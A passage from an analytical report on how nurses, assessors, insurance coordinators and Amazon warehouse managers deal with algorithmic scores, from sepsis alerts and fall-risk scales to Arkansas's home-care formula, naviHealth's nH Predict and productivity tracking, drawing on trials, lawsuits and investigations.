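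Good alerts, followed by a good response, probably help patients on average. That gives a nurse a reason to take an alert seriously, but a weaker reason to carry out every step of a protocol for a patient with failing kidneys, because a standard treatment that helps on average can still harm some patients.

Another system, CONCERN, uses signs of nurses' worry to detect deterioration. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check more often and at unusual hours, and the software looks for those patterns in their records. *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) describes its hourly green, yellow and red ratings. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a randomised trial with about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, 0.55% of patients died in hospital where staff had the tool, compared with 0.95% where they did not. The trial measured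 general deterioration and not only sepsis. Its result suggests that nurses' judgment contains information that other warning systems do not use, which makes it harder to justify requiring nurses to put an alert ahead of their own judgment.

### Nurses who took the algorithm's side at Duke

At Duke University's hospital, nurses had to defend an algorithm to sceptical physicians. Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model introduced in the emergency department in November 2018, scores patients every hour. Emergency physicians had no time to watch another app, so the hospital gave the job to its rapid response nurses, who already monitored patients across the hospital (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). When the app flagged a patient, one of these nurses phoned the emergency physician, who decided whether the patient had sepsis.

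These calls reversed the usual chain of command, and the nurses and physicians often did not know one another. "Are you kidding me?" one nurse remembered thinking. *AI Can Help Patients* reports that some physicians met the calls with indifference or suspicion. When the physicians asked why the model had flagged a patient, Sarro, a leader of the nursing team, had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm".

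Elish (2018) studied the project's early stages through about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. In *Repairing Innovation*, a later report on the same project, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts to make the tool acceptable "repair work". The nurses learned to discuss several patients in one call and to call when the physicians were least busy. Head nurses held pizza parties to build support among their colleagues.

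The nurses made a real difference to whether anyone acted on the scores. But they were relaying the model's warnings about patients they monitored from elsewhere in the hospital, and the physician could still decline to act. Hao reports that managers and clinicians believed the tool had greatly reduced deaths from sepsis, though the evidence was then anecdotal. The fieldwork is most useful for showing that nurses may side with an algorithm against a physician, despite some social friction, because they think it will help the patient.

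### Fall-risk scores and the patient who wants to get up

With falls, patients often say exactly what they want. Many hospitals use the Morse Fall Scale, a six-item form that a nurse fills in and the hospital's software usually adds up. Suppose an 80-year-old man recovering from pneumonia fell at home last month (25 points), has a second diagnosis (15), has an intravenous line (20) and walks with a weak gait (10). His total is 70, and many hospitals treat 45 or more as high risk. A nurse switches on a bed alarm, which sounds if he gets up, and tells him not to walk without help.

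A patient with a high fall-risk score needs the toilet at three in the morning. He presses the call button, waits ten minutes and starts to get up. The alarm brings a nurse, who can help him walk, persuade him to use a bedpan, or tell him to lie down until someone is free. His stated wish is to walk to the toilet, and the score counts as an adverse recommendation because it has led to a rule against walking there alone. If the nurse walks with him, he gets what he wants and the nurse keeps to the rule. The conflict is worst on a busy ward, where nobody has time to walk with him.

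One item on the scale can count a patient's view of his own abilities as a risk factor. The nurse asks whether he can go to the bathroom alone and compares his answer with the instructions in his chart. If he claims more independence than the chart allows, the nurse may record that he overestimates his abilities, which adds 15 points. The item is sensible because patients who misjudge their strength do fall, but a patient who judges his strength correctly and disagrees with a cautious instruction gets the same 15 points. Similarly, a parent who disputed an allegation could gain points on the child-protection form that Bosk studied.

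Patients have understandable reasons for getting up. Haines, Lee and colleagues (2015) interviewed patients, carers and health professionals for *Why do hospitalized older adults take risks that may lead to falls?* Patients' reasons included wanting to test their physical limits, being reluctant to ask for help, and getting help too late. A fall-risk score cannot distinguish a confused patient from one who has sensibly stopped waiting for help.

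### The pressure to have no falls

Hospitals count falls on each ward, and many aim for zero, but nobody keeps a comparable count of patients who wanted to walk and didn't. Since October 2008, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has refused to pay hospitals extra for treating certain injuries from falls during a stay.

For *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients*, King, Pecanac and colleagues (2018) interviewed 27 nurses and nursing assistants. The staff described intense messages from nursing managers about preventing falls, and said they had come to fear a fall on their shift. Some responded by restricting patients whom the hospital had labelled at risk, partly to protect themselves and their unit. The sample is small and people can misreport their own behaviour, but these accounts did not flatter the people who gave them.

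Staying in bed is itself dangerous for older patients because they lose strength quickly. Brown, Redden and colleagues (2009), in *The Underrecognized Epidemic of Low Mobility During Hospitalization of Older Adults*, fitted 45 older veterans with motion sensors. The men spent 83% of their hospital stay lying down and about 43 minutes a day standing or walking, although most could walk on their own before admission. The sensors didn't record why the men stayed in bed, so illness and habit may explain much of that time. A nurse who tells a steady patient to stay in bed may prevent a fall in the hospital but make one more likely after he goes home.

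### Whether alarms and scores prevent falls

Trials have found little sign that bed alarms prevent many injuries, which weakens nurses' argument for overruling a patient who objects to one. *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients* (Shorr, Chandler and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in 16 nursing units of an American hospital, with 27,672 patients. Half of the units, chosen at random, received training and support to use alarms more. Alarm use on those units rose to about 64 days per 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 on the other units, but the number of falls did not go down. Most patients never had an alarm, so the trial might have missed a benefit for a small group at very high risk.

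A British trial, *REFINE* (Sahota, Drummond and colleagues, 2014), randomised 1,839 patients individually and gave half of them pressure sensors on the bed and chair, linked to nurses' pagers. It found no significant difference in bedside falls. An alarm goes off when a patient is already moving, and the patient may fall before the nurse arrives.

Scores have done no better as a basis for choosing precautions. In an Australian programme called 6-PACK, nurses scored patients' risk and chose from six measures for those at high risk, including an alarm, a low bed and supervision in the bathroom. Barker, Morello and colleagues (2016) tested it on 24 wards with more than 46,000 admissions. Nurses on the wards that used it took more precautions, but falls and injuries did not decrease. In a trial at ten Australian hospitals, Morris and colleagues (2021) found that falls did not increase when staff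 stopped calculating a score and chose precautions by clinical reasoning. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advised hospitals in 2013 not to use such tools to predict which patients would fall.

Talking to the patients was more promising. Hill, McPhail and colleagues (2015) tested individual education in eight Australian rehabilitation units. Trained staff discussed each patient's risks with them and helped them plan how to avoid a fall. Ward staff also received feedback on what the patients had said. The units had 7.8 falls per 1,000 patient-days with the programme and 13.8 without it. The sessions were for patients who could understand and remember the advice, so they would not suit someone with severe dementia. For the man who wants to walk to the toilet, the evidence for education is stronger than the evidence for the alarm.

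### What the right to refuse treatment changes

A competent adult patient, meaning one who can understand the choice, weigh it and communicate a decision, may refuse medical treatment even when refusing is dangerous. In *Cruzan* (1990), the United States Supreme Court assumed that this right extended to food and water supplied through a tube. Federal rules for hospitals in Medicare also protect the right to refuse treatment.

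The right to refuse does change the sepsis cases. If Beebe's patient had been competent and had refused the blood draw, neither the alert, the protocol nor a physician's order would have given her authority to take his blood. In that one respect, a competent patient has more power to stop the sequence than the nurse, who may need someone's approval to do so.

But patients can hardly use the right if they don't know there is a decision to make. A nurse may say only that the doctor wants some blood, and most people agree. They may never learn that software prompted the test or that the nurse thinks it is unnecessary. National Nurses United wants hospitals to obtain informed consent before they use AI to diagnose or treat anyone, which would give patients an earlier chance to object. The consent requirement would be hard to apply to a program that scores every patient every 15 minutes, and a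 patient who opted out might lose a useful warning.

Sepsis can also leave a patient unable to make a decision about refusing treatment. Confusion is one of the three signs that triggered alerts in the SCREEN trial, and it is also a reason to doubt a patient's competence. In an emergency, staff can generally treat someone who cannot decide and has left no known refusal. But neither a high score nor a patient's disagreement with it shows whether the patient is competent.

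The man who wants to walk to the toilet has a right to do so, but it is limited. A nurse may not hold a competent man down because he scored 70 for fall risk. Medicare rules allow physical restraint only to protect someone's immediate physical safety, and only when less restrictive measures would not work. He can also object to the alarm, which a nurse may switch off after explaining the risk and recording his choice.

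Under the same rules, the right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand treatment that staff consider unnecessary or inappropriate. The patient can decline to stay in bed, but the hospital doesn't have to keep someone free to walk with him at three in the morning. His refusal also doesn't change his fall-risk score, and the ward must still count any fall.

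## Home-care hours and rehabilitation stays: assessors bound to a formula

Hospital patients can refuse a treatment but cannot insist on one. That limit matters more to disabled people who need help at home and older people recovering in a nursing home after an operation, because they are asking someone else to pay for their care. In Arkansas, a nurse interviewed the person and a formula set their hours of home care. At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, a care coordinator followed the patient's recovery, and the nH Predict model estimated when they would be ready to leave. In the cases that reached lawyers and reporters, people wanted more care than the calculation allowed.

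### How Arkansas took the decision away from nurses

Arkansas pays for aides who help older and disabled people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet at home. The programme, now called ARChoices, is part of Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It exists to keep people out of nursing homes, which cost far more.

According to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for clients, until 2013 a state nurse visited each applicant, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to give. The state then introduced a form with more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours. In January 2016 it added an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into 23 groups and gives everyone in a group the same weekly hours. Nurses still asked the questions but no longer had any say over the hours.

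The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that federal officials had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. There is a reasonable case for such a tool, since two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs, and a client cannot get more hours from a formula by arguing well. But if the questions miss a person's needs, that person has nobody to appeal to at the interview.

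### From an interview to 32 hours

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. She needs help to get out of bed, bathe and use the toilet. After she moved to Arkansas in 2008, a nurse allotted her 56 hours of help a week, the most the programme allowed.

Under the new system, the nurse's job was to score how much help Dobbs needed with each task. On the scale in Legal Aid's guide, 0 means independent, 4 means extensive assistance and 6 means total dependence. The form also asked about diagnoses, treatments and problems such as pressure sores. The software used the answers to put Dobbs in one of the 23 groups, then looked up the hours for that group, which were 32.

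Dobbs had lost 24 hours of help a week, or 43%, going from an average of eight hours a day to about four and a half. Cerebral palsy is permanent, so the cut did not reflect a recovery. The nurse could see how much help Dobbs needed but had no power to add hours.

A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the programme, or about 4,000, had lost hours. The rest kept the same hours or gained some. The state did not say how large the cuts and increases were, so these figures don't show whether the state was mainly reducing care or moving it from some people to others.

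About 100 people had asked Legal Aid for help by 2017. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week and lost 20% to 60% of those hours. These clients were probably worse off than the average person who lost hours, because people with large cuts had the most reason to call a lawyer. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the organisation whose lawyer brought the cases, describes people lying in their own waste, getting bedsores because nobody turned them, and missing medical appointments.

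### What the nurse could still change

The nurse still controlled the answers. Scoring a man as needing "extensive" instead of "limited" help with the toilet might move him into a group with more hours, but if he stayed in the same group, his hours would not change.

Legal Aid of Arkansas told clients to bring medical records and a relative or caregiver to the interview, and to ask the nurse what the possible scores were. It warned that nurses sometimes rushed or recorded people as more capable than they were. A nurse's mistake could therefore reduce a client's hours, but nurses had no direct way to award more.

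Wisconsin's caseworkers could influence their software's results because they had learned which answers mattered. Arkansas's nurses did not know how the algorithm worked, according to Legal Aid, so even a nurse who wanted to help would have had to guess which answers made a difference.

The assessors couldn't explain the result to the client either. The algorithm was 16 pages long. The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

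Clients could appeal within 30 days, but they kept their old hours during the appeal only if they filed within 10. Those who kept their hours and lost owed the state for the extra care. Legal Aid reassured clients that the state could not take their Social Security or Medicaid to recover the debt, but the prospect of a bill may still have discouraged some from appealing.

The nurses could not choose between the client and the formula, so these conflicts were not full disputes. The agreement rate would have been 100% however the nurses felt about the cuts.

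### Errors that came out in litigation

The lawsuits exposed faults in both the formula and the software. The state admitted that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's hours. In a federal trial in 2016, the state's software and the founder of the Resource Utilization Groups system produced different results for the same client. The software also mishandled cerebral palsy, the condition Dobbs has, and so assigned hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

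These faults weaken the claim that the tool was objective. A formula applied the same way to everyone can still consistently misjudge people with a particular condition. In Allegheny County, screeners partly made up for faulty scores because they could act on what they had heard and read. Arkansas's nurses met clients in person, which should have made some errors easier to notice, but they had no authority to correct the hours.

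### Rulings about notice

Legal Aid of Arkansas filed the first case on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood, 34, and Ethel Jacobs, 90, arguing that the cuts were arbitrary and could force both into nursing homes (*Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS*, 2016). In October 2016, a federal judge ruled that the state's notice to a 90-year-old recipient had not properly explained why she was losing hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. The state rewrote its notices but kept using the algorithm.

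Seven people then sued in state court over how the department had adopted the system, which they alleged had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The court found that they were likely to win and that the cuts would do them irreparable harm.

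Judge Wendell Griffen went further on 14 May 2018 and barred the state from using the algorithm at all, because the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the programme had about 8,000 people in it. But the department proposed an emergency rule allowing the formula, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula* (2018).

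A court then held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned the order in 2019. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have got around Griffen's ban by going to the legislature. He also noted that the department had given no indication that it had asked federal officials whether it could allocate hours another way, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reports.

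The main rulings concerned whether the state had explained the cuts and consulted the public. They did not settle how many hours anyone needed, and a state that followed the correct procedure could still have adopted a formula that nurses had no power to override.

Arkansas introduced another system in 2019. It ended one person's eligibility and cut the hours of two others, and all three sued. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023), they won a $460,000 settlement that covered compensation and legal costs. It also required improvements for about 11,000 people. The National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* describes a similar lawsuit over an algorithm that allegedly cut home care for people with developmental disabilities.

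### A predicted date for leaving the nursing home

In the second case, staff had some power to grant more care. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, a patient may need daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Traditional Medicare can cover up to 100 days of this, as long as the patient continues to meet its criteria. UnitedHealth and several other insurers use naviHealth to manage these stays.

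Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for STAT, a health news outlet, in a series reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They describe a care coordinator entering the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The coordinator answered questions such as whether he could eat with a spoon and how much help he needed to reach the toilet. nH Predict compared him with similar patients in a database of six million and estimated a 17-day stay.

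Such a prediction can be useful. Most patients would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower, and a likely date gives the family time to arrange equipment or a carer. Nursing homes have also kept some patients longer than necessary because longer stays earned them more money. Several former naviHealth employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand patients, and that they objected to how managers used it.

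But how long past patients stayed may differ from how long they needed to stay. Some left because their money or insurance ran out, and others because a family member could look after them. Even an accurate average is too short for many patients who recover more slowly.

Frances Walter, 85, had a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days of rehabilitation. On day 17 her insurer, another naviHealth client, stopped paying, although according to her notes she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

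KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and their advocates in several states had noticed coverage ending on the predicted date. This pattern is suspicious but not conclusive, because decisions will also cluster around that date if staff schedule reviews around it, even when reviewers consider each patient carefully.

### Who could extend a stay

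According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator is a licensed professional, such as a nurse or physical therapist, who may approve more care. Only a medical director, who is a physician, may deny it. A medical director reviews the case if the coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

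In principle, this arrangement favours the patient. A coordinator who thinks someone needs another week can approve it, but only a physician can refuse it. Under Allegheny's high-risk default, by contrast, staff needed extra approval not to investigate a family.

Former employees told STAT that managers questioned coordinators who tried to extend stays and suggested retraining for those who did it repeatedly. In 2021, employees complained internally that physicians were ending coverage for patients whom coordinators had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told staff that one physician wasn't necessarily reading everything they sent. The company said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained physicians to read the whole file.

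Coordinators also had a script for nursing homes that resisted a discharge. If a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, the coordinator could reply that the prediction was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the script was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question could do that, but it also put the burden on the nurse to show that the prediction was wrong.

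### A 1% target

The strongest evidence of pressure comes from naviHealth's own performance documents. In 2022, the company told coordinators to keep their patients' total days within 3% of nH Predict's estimate, and in 2023 it lowered the target to less than 1%. In STAT's example, ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay for no more than 101.

One difficult case could far exceed that allowance. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient who was predicted to stay 13.2 days but needed intravenous medicine for another 16. If the coordinator approved all 16 extra days and every other patient left exactly when predicted, staying within 1% would require predictions totalling at least 1,600 days, or about 94 patients at 17 days each. The coordinator for the man in his 80s had 27 patients at the time.

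Shorter stays could make up the difference. The 2023 target counted patients who chose to recover at home or went back to hospital quickly, so an early return to hospital could improve the coordinator's figures even though it might mean the recovery had gone badly.

The target resembles an agreement rate but is a weaker measure of individual decisions. A total within 1% of the prediction would not prove that staff had followed nH Predict for each patient, because if one patient stays ten days longer than predicted and another leaves ten days early, the differences cancel out. The target would still give a coordinator a reason to hesitate before extending any stay.

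Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator, told STAT that families screamed at her and she answered that she was only a messenger. Managers asked her why so many of her patients appealed. naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing its goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. Her account is good evidence that the target mattered, but it doesn't show that naviHealth would have fired her for missing that target alone.

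The company told STAT that the 1% target was one of several measures, that it used company-wide data, and that it did not apply the target to an individual patient's care. It also denied giving employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. The documents show that managers measured coordinators against the target, but it is harder to establish how often that changed a decision, because STAT relied on a small number of former employees, most of them anonymous.

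### What the Senate found

In October 2024, Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to STAT's summary, quoted by the Association of Health Care Journalists, all three increasingly refused to pay for rehabilitation after adopting new technology. UnitedHealth's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022.

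Those figures cover requests for approval before care begins, whereas most of STAT's evidence about targets concerns patients already in a nursing home. It is also unclear from the figures why denials rose. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and changed staff training and performance goals, so the software may have had less effect than the managers.

STAT reported that coordinators had used nH Predict to screen requests before admission. UnitedHealth says they have not done so since May 2023, and that medical directors never relied on it to refuse such requests. The Senate report cited STAT's journalism at least ten times, so the two investigations are not entirely independent. However, the denial rates add evidence the former employees could not provide.

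### What appeal figures can show

Patients who lose coverage can ask an outside contractor to review the decision quickly. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, such appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, partly because more people had joined the plans. Still, many patients made it known that they wanted their coverage to continue.

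Patients who won an appeal often gained only a little time. A former coordinator told STAT that a supervisor had instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. Gary Bent, a retired professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. He went home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day, and spent three weeks there with bacterial meningitis. The company said repeated denials could follow a disagreement with the contractor or a change in circumstances, such as a new wheelchair ramp.

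Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate" (Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). The figure is based on how often patients won their appeals, which is different from how often the model was wrong.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 10 of them, and 9 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.9%, if every one was wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but some may be too ill to do so. A high reversal rate therefore doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong, though it is a good reason to inspect them.

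Even a full count of wrongful denials would not measure the model's accuracy, because a physician might ignore a correct prediction or make a correct decision despite a bad one. Comparing predictions with actual stays could also mislead, because if staff try to end stays on the predicted date, they will make the predictions look accurate. A fair test would need patients whose discharge date did not depend on the prediction. When STAT investigated, naviHealth had published no study of the model's real-world performance.

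### UnitedHealth's defence and the Lokken lawsuit

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. In its 2026 memorandum, the company says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Coordinators use it to plan for discharge and to help set review dates, though they may choose other dates based on their clinical judgment.

Even under this defence, the tool can matter, because the timing of a patient's review affects when coverage can end, whether or not the physician sees the prediction. In at least one recorded case, a physician did see it. In 2019, two days before Frances Walter's insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while arguing that she no longer qualified for coverage. This was before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and citing the estimate does not prove that it decided the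 matter.

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Lokken, a Wisconsin man, had fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth stopped covering his care that July. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

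In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and what the company expected to gain from it, but not the source code. The court also required records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators. UnitedHealth had wanted to limit some of this material to medical directors. The judge put off deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

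In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth denied the central allegations and said that the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would allow the plaintiffs to represent other patients. On 1 September, the court had given the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The latest filing that Georgetown Law lists is a scheduling order of 18 September. By then, nearly three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether the company broke its promise.

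### Having no power, and paying for using it

Arkansas wrote its restriction into the system, so lawyers could identify the rule and challenge how the state had adopted it. Under naviHealth's written procedure, clinicians make the decision. A court has to look at targets, disciplinary files and the treatment of people who asked for longer stays to find out whether the clinicians were free to make it.

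The difference also affects what a patient can gain by persuading the worker. Dobbs could have convinced her nurse and still received 32 hours. A naviHealth patient who convinced a coordinator had an ally with some authority, but the coordinator might have to explain the extra days to a manager. Michelle Freed recalled that when she argued with a coordinator about her mother's care, the coordinator said, "You have to stay in your lane or else."

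Letting Arkansas's nurses override the formula would have changed their position immediately. naviHealth's coordinators could already approve care, so a policy restating that power would have done little while their managers kept the 1% target.

Some coordinators had less power than that. STAT obtained rules requiring staff who handled admission requests to send certain cases straight to a physician, including most requests from permanent nursing home residents. Staff could not approve these cases, and they said physicians usually refused them. The company said the cases needed a physician's expertise. It dropped the restrictions in November 2023, after an internal review found that frontline staff could handle more of the cases. One employee said of the change, "You tied our hands so tight, and then all of sudden ..."

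## Warehouse managers: productivity metrics and automated staffing

Managers in an Amazon warehouse, like naviHealth's coordinators, answer to their superiors for numbers that software calculates, but here the people affected are the managers' own staff. Nearly all the evidence concerns Amazon, which researchers, reporters and American senators have studied closely. Amazon's software measures each worker's pace, and at some sites it now also recommends how many people should work in each area, but managers have found ways around both the measurements and the recommendations.

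### From a scan to a warning

A picker, who collects ordered items from the shelves, starts her shift by scanning the barcode on her badge. She then scans each item, its location and the container she puts it in. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) explains how these scans become measures of her work. Her rate is the number of items she handles per hour, and her "takt time" is the average number of seconds between scans. If the gap between two scans is too long, the system may record it as time off task.

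Expected rates depend on the job and the building. Amazon workers interviewed for the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) reported targets of up to 450 items an hour for picking and 600 for sealing small packages, or one every six seconds. Staff of the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, wrote the report. They relied heavily on workers who had volunteered their stories, and they said Amazon had given them very few documents.

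Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. It told the committee that it compares each worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says this is rare. In 2020 the rule applied only to those who also worked at half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not establish whether this condition still held. Without it, the slowest 5% may face discipline however fast everyone works.

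Amazon has changed its rules on inactivity. Raw Story's *New documents reveal harsh scrutiny Amazon workers toil under in warehouses* describes the earlier rules. A worker could get a written warning for 30 minutes off task in a day, and could be fired for 120 minutes in one day or for 30 minutes on three days within a year. Amazon has since told the Senate committee that it counts "unknown idle time" once a worker has been logged out without a valid reason for a total of 30 minutes, or when a logged-in worker is inactive. It records "time off task" only when a worker has more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift.

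Scan records don't show why a worker stopped. Suppose a packer works at the expected 250 items an hour, but the conveyor belt stops for 12 minutes. She packs 200 items that hour, 20% below target, and her record looks the same as if she had spent those 12 minutes chatting. Some jobs, such as carrying empty containers to pickers, produce no scans, so someone has to enter the work by hand.

### How a manager can excuse a low figure

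One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees called the usual remedy for a gap in a worker's activity "bridging dead time". The worker explains the gap, and the manager either clears it or lets it count. A gap of three to five minutes could be enough to prompt questions.

The Senate committee obtained a record of one such conversation. On 22 December 2023, Amazon's system showed 48 minutes of unexplained idle time for a worker in DuPont, Washington. The worker said they had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes, which the record describes as time spent walking there and back, and the worker received a written warning for the other 34.

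The manager had some power to protect the worker and used it to excuse part of the recorded time, but still issued a warning. Excusing another five minutes would have brought the total below the 30 minutes in Amazon's definition and might have prevented the warning. The manager may have disbelieved the rest of the explanation or thought the rules allowed no more.

Managers have less choice about whether to raise the subject. The committee found that low-level managers at several warehouses had to use a program called Apollo to check on the slowest workers every shift. The program prompted them to ask a worker for their rate and takt time from the previous shift. One manager said her superiors blamed poor results on missed checks. She disliked pressing people to work harder and asked, "What if that person's having a bad day?"

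The earlier rules that Raw Story describes went further, requiring managers to write up the worst offender for time off task on each shift. Under that rule, a manager could excuse a particular worker but not everyone.

### Automatic warnings and supervisors' power to override them

Amazon has also used software that tracked workers' productivity and automatically issued warnings or terminations, according to documents obtained by the technology news site The Verge and summarised in Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*. Amazon said supervisors could override the software. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan Boxes Faster* reports on a similar system in Canada, which according to an internal document could "progress to termination".

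Both descriptions can be true. If a warning takes effect unless a supervisor steps in, the default works against the worker, much as Allegheny's high-risk default works against the parent. The important figure is how often supervisors step in, which Amazon has not published.

Court papers show how many disciplinary notices Amazon issued. A Reuters investigation reprinted by Claims Journal gives totals for three warehouses in the year to April 2020, counting warnings, suspensions and firings.

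| Warehouse | Notices | Workers | Notices per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | More than 15,000 | About 4,200 | 3.6 |
| Staten Island, New York | More than 13,000 | About 5,300 | 2.5 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | More than 5,000 | About 4,800 | 1.0 |

The last column is approximate, because two of the worker counts date from December 2020 and many more people may have worked in each building during the year. Managers in North Haven may have excused more low figures than those in Robbinsville, or North Haven's workers may have had easier targets or better attendance. Calculating an override rate would also require knowing how many low figures managers excused.

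The same records include a reprimand for six minutes off task and a warning for reaching 94% of a productivity goal. Amazon told Reuters that such write-ups did not reflect its current policies and that it had begun averaging inactivity over a longer period before approaching workers. It also acknowledged that some managers had wrongly used discipline instead of coaching. Managers can therefore make the system harsher for workers as well as more lenient.

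In one case from North Haven, a manager confronted a dock worker, Roshawn Heslop, about leaving his post. Heslop said he had gone to fetch a tool, but the manager doubted it. Heslop swore, and the manager emailed human resources three times encouraging them to discipline him for his language. They eventually put him on probation. Nothing in the account suggests that software had recommended this.

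HR can also cancel discipline that a manager has started. Michael Garrigan, an entry-level manager at Amazon in Phoenix from 2020 to early 2022, said HR was so worried about losing staff that it exempted workers from write-ups. "It was almost impossible to get fired as a worker," he said (Fortune, 2022). Those workers might have lost their jobs in a year when Amazon could hire more easily.

### Workers' accounts of faulty data

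Workers say that getting an error in their tracking record corrected depends a good deal on which manager they ask. Over two years, Cheon and Erickson studied three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 workers, each from a different warehouse, in 12 American states. They interviewed no managers. Nearly all the workers said the tracking system often recorded their work wrongly, for example because a scanner had logged them out or a conveyor had stopped.

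One worker's record showed an hour-long break that he said he had not taken. His managers believed him. He credited his good relationship with them and thought other people might have had trouble. Another worker said that managers sometimes accepted his explanations and sometimes gave him a verbal warning for something that wasn't his fault. If managers correct errors mainly for people they like, human review protects those people but leaves other workers with faulty records.

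According to one worker, some managers also altered accurate data, editing employees' activity records to hide hours so that the output per hour they reported looked better. As with the altered assessments in Wisconsin, the final record doesn't show the override, but these managers were improving their own results.

Workers also learned to manipulate the figures. A worker with ten copies of a book could scan one copy ten times and then shelve all ten together, which made the work look faster. Friends scanned items for each other so that a trip away from the workstation did not register. Good figures may therefore mislead a manager as much as bad ones. Cheon and Erickson found their interviewees through online forums where people often discuss problems at work, so the interviewees' experiences may not be typical.

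### What managers in Poland said they did

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* presents the managers' side through interviews with 26 managers from Amazon's Polish warehouses, 14 in 2018 and 2019 and 12 between 2023 and 2025. They ranged from entry-level area managers to operations managers who oversaw shifts and departments. The researchers recruited them through informal networks and by asking participants to suggest others. They acknowledge that this can attract unusually frustrated people, so they looked for managers who did not fit the pattern and compared the interviews with company documents and data.

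Several managers described protecting workers from productivity metrics. One said he and his colleagues could "discredit" a performance report when a worker blamed a broken computer. Another tried not to mention specific figures, and asked slow workers whether something had gone wrong, even if he suspected they were slacking. At staff evaluations, managers quoted Amazon's Leadership Principles to defend people with poor assessments or argue for their promotion.

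Such leniency could be risky. The manager who talked about discrediting reports said he had often disagreed with HR about how to treat employees. "I took the employees' side, not the side of the rules," he said. He said he lost HR's backing as a result, so nobody warned him when a colleague was "setting a trap" for him. Another manager found that leniency required so much extra work and explanation that it was impossible to keep up.

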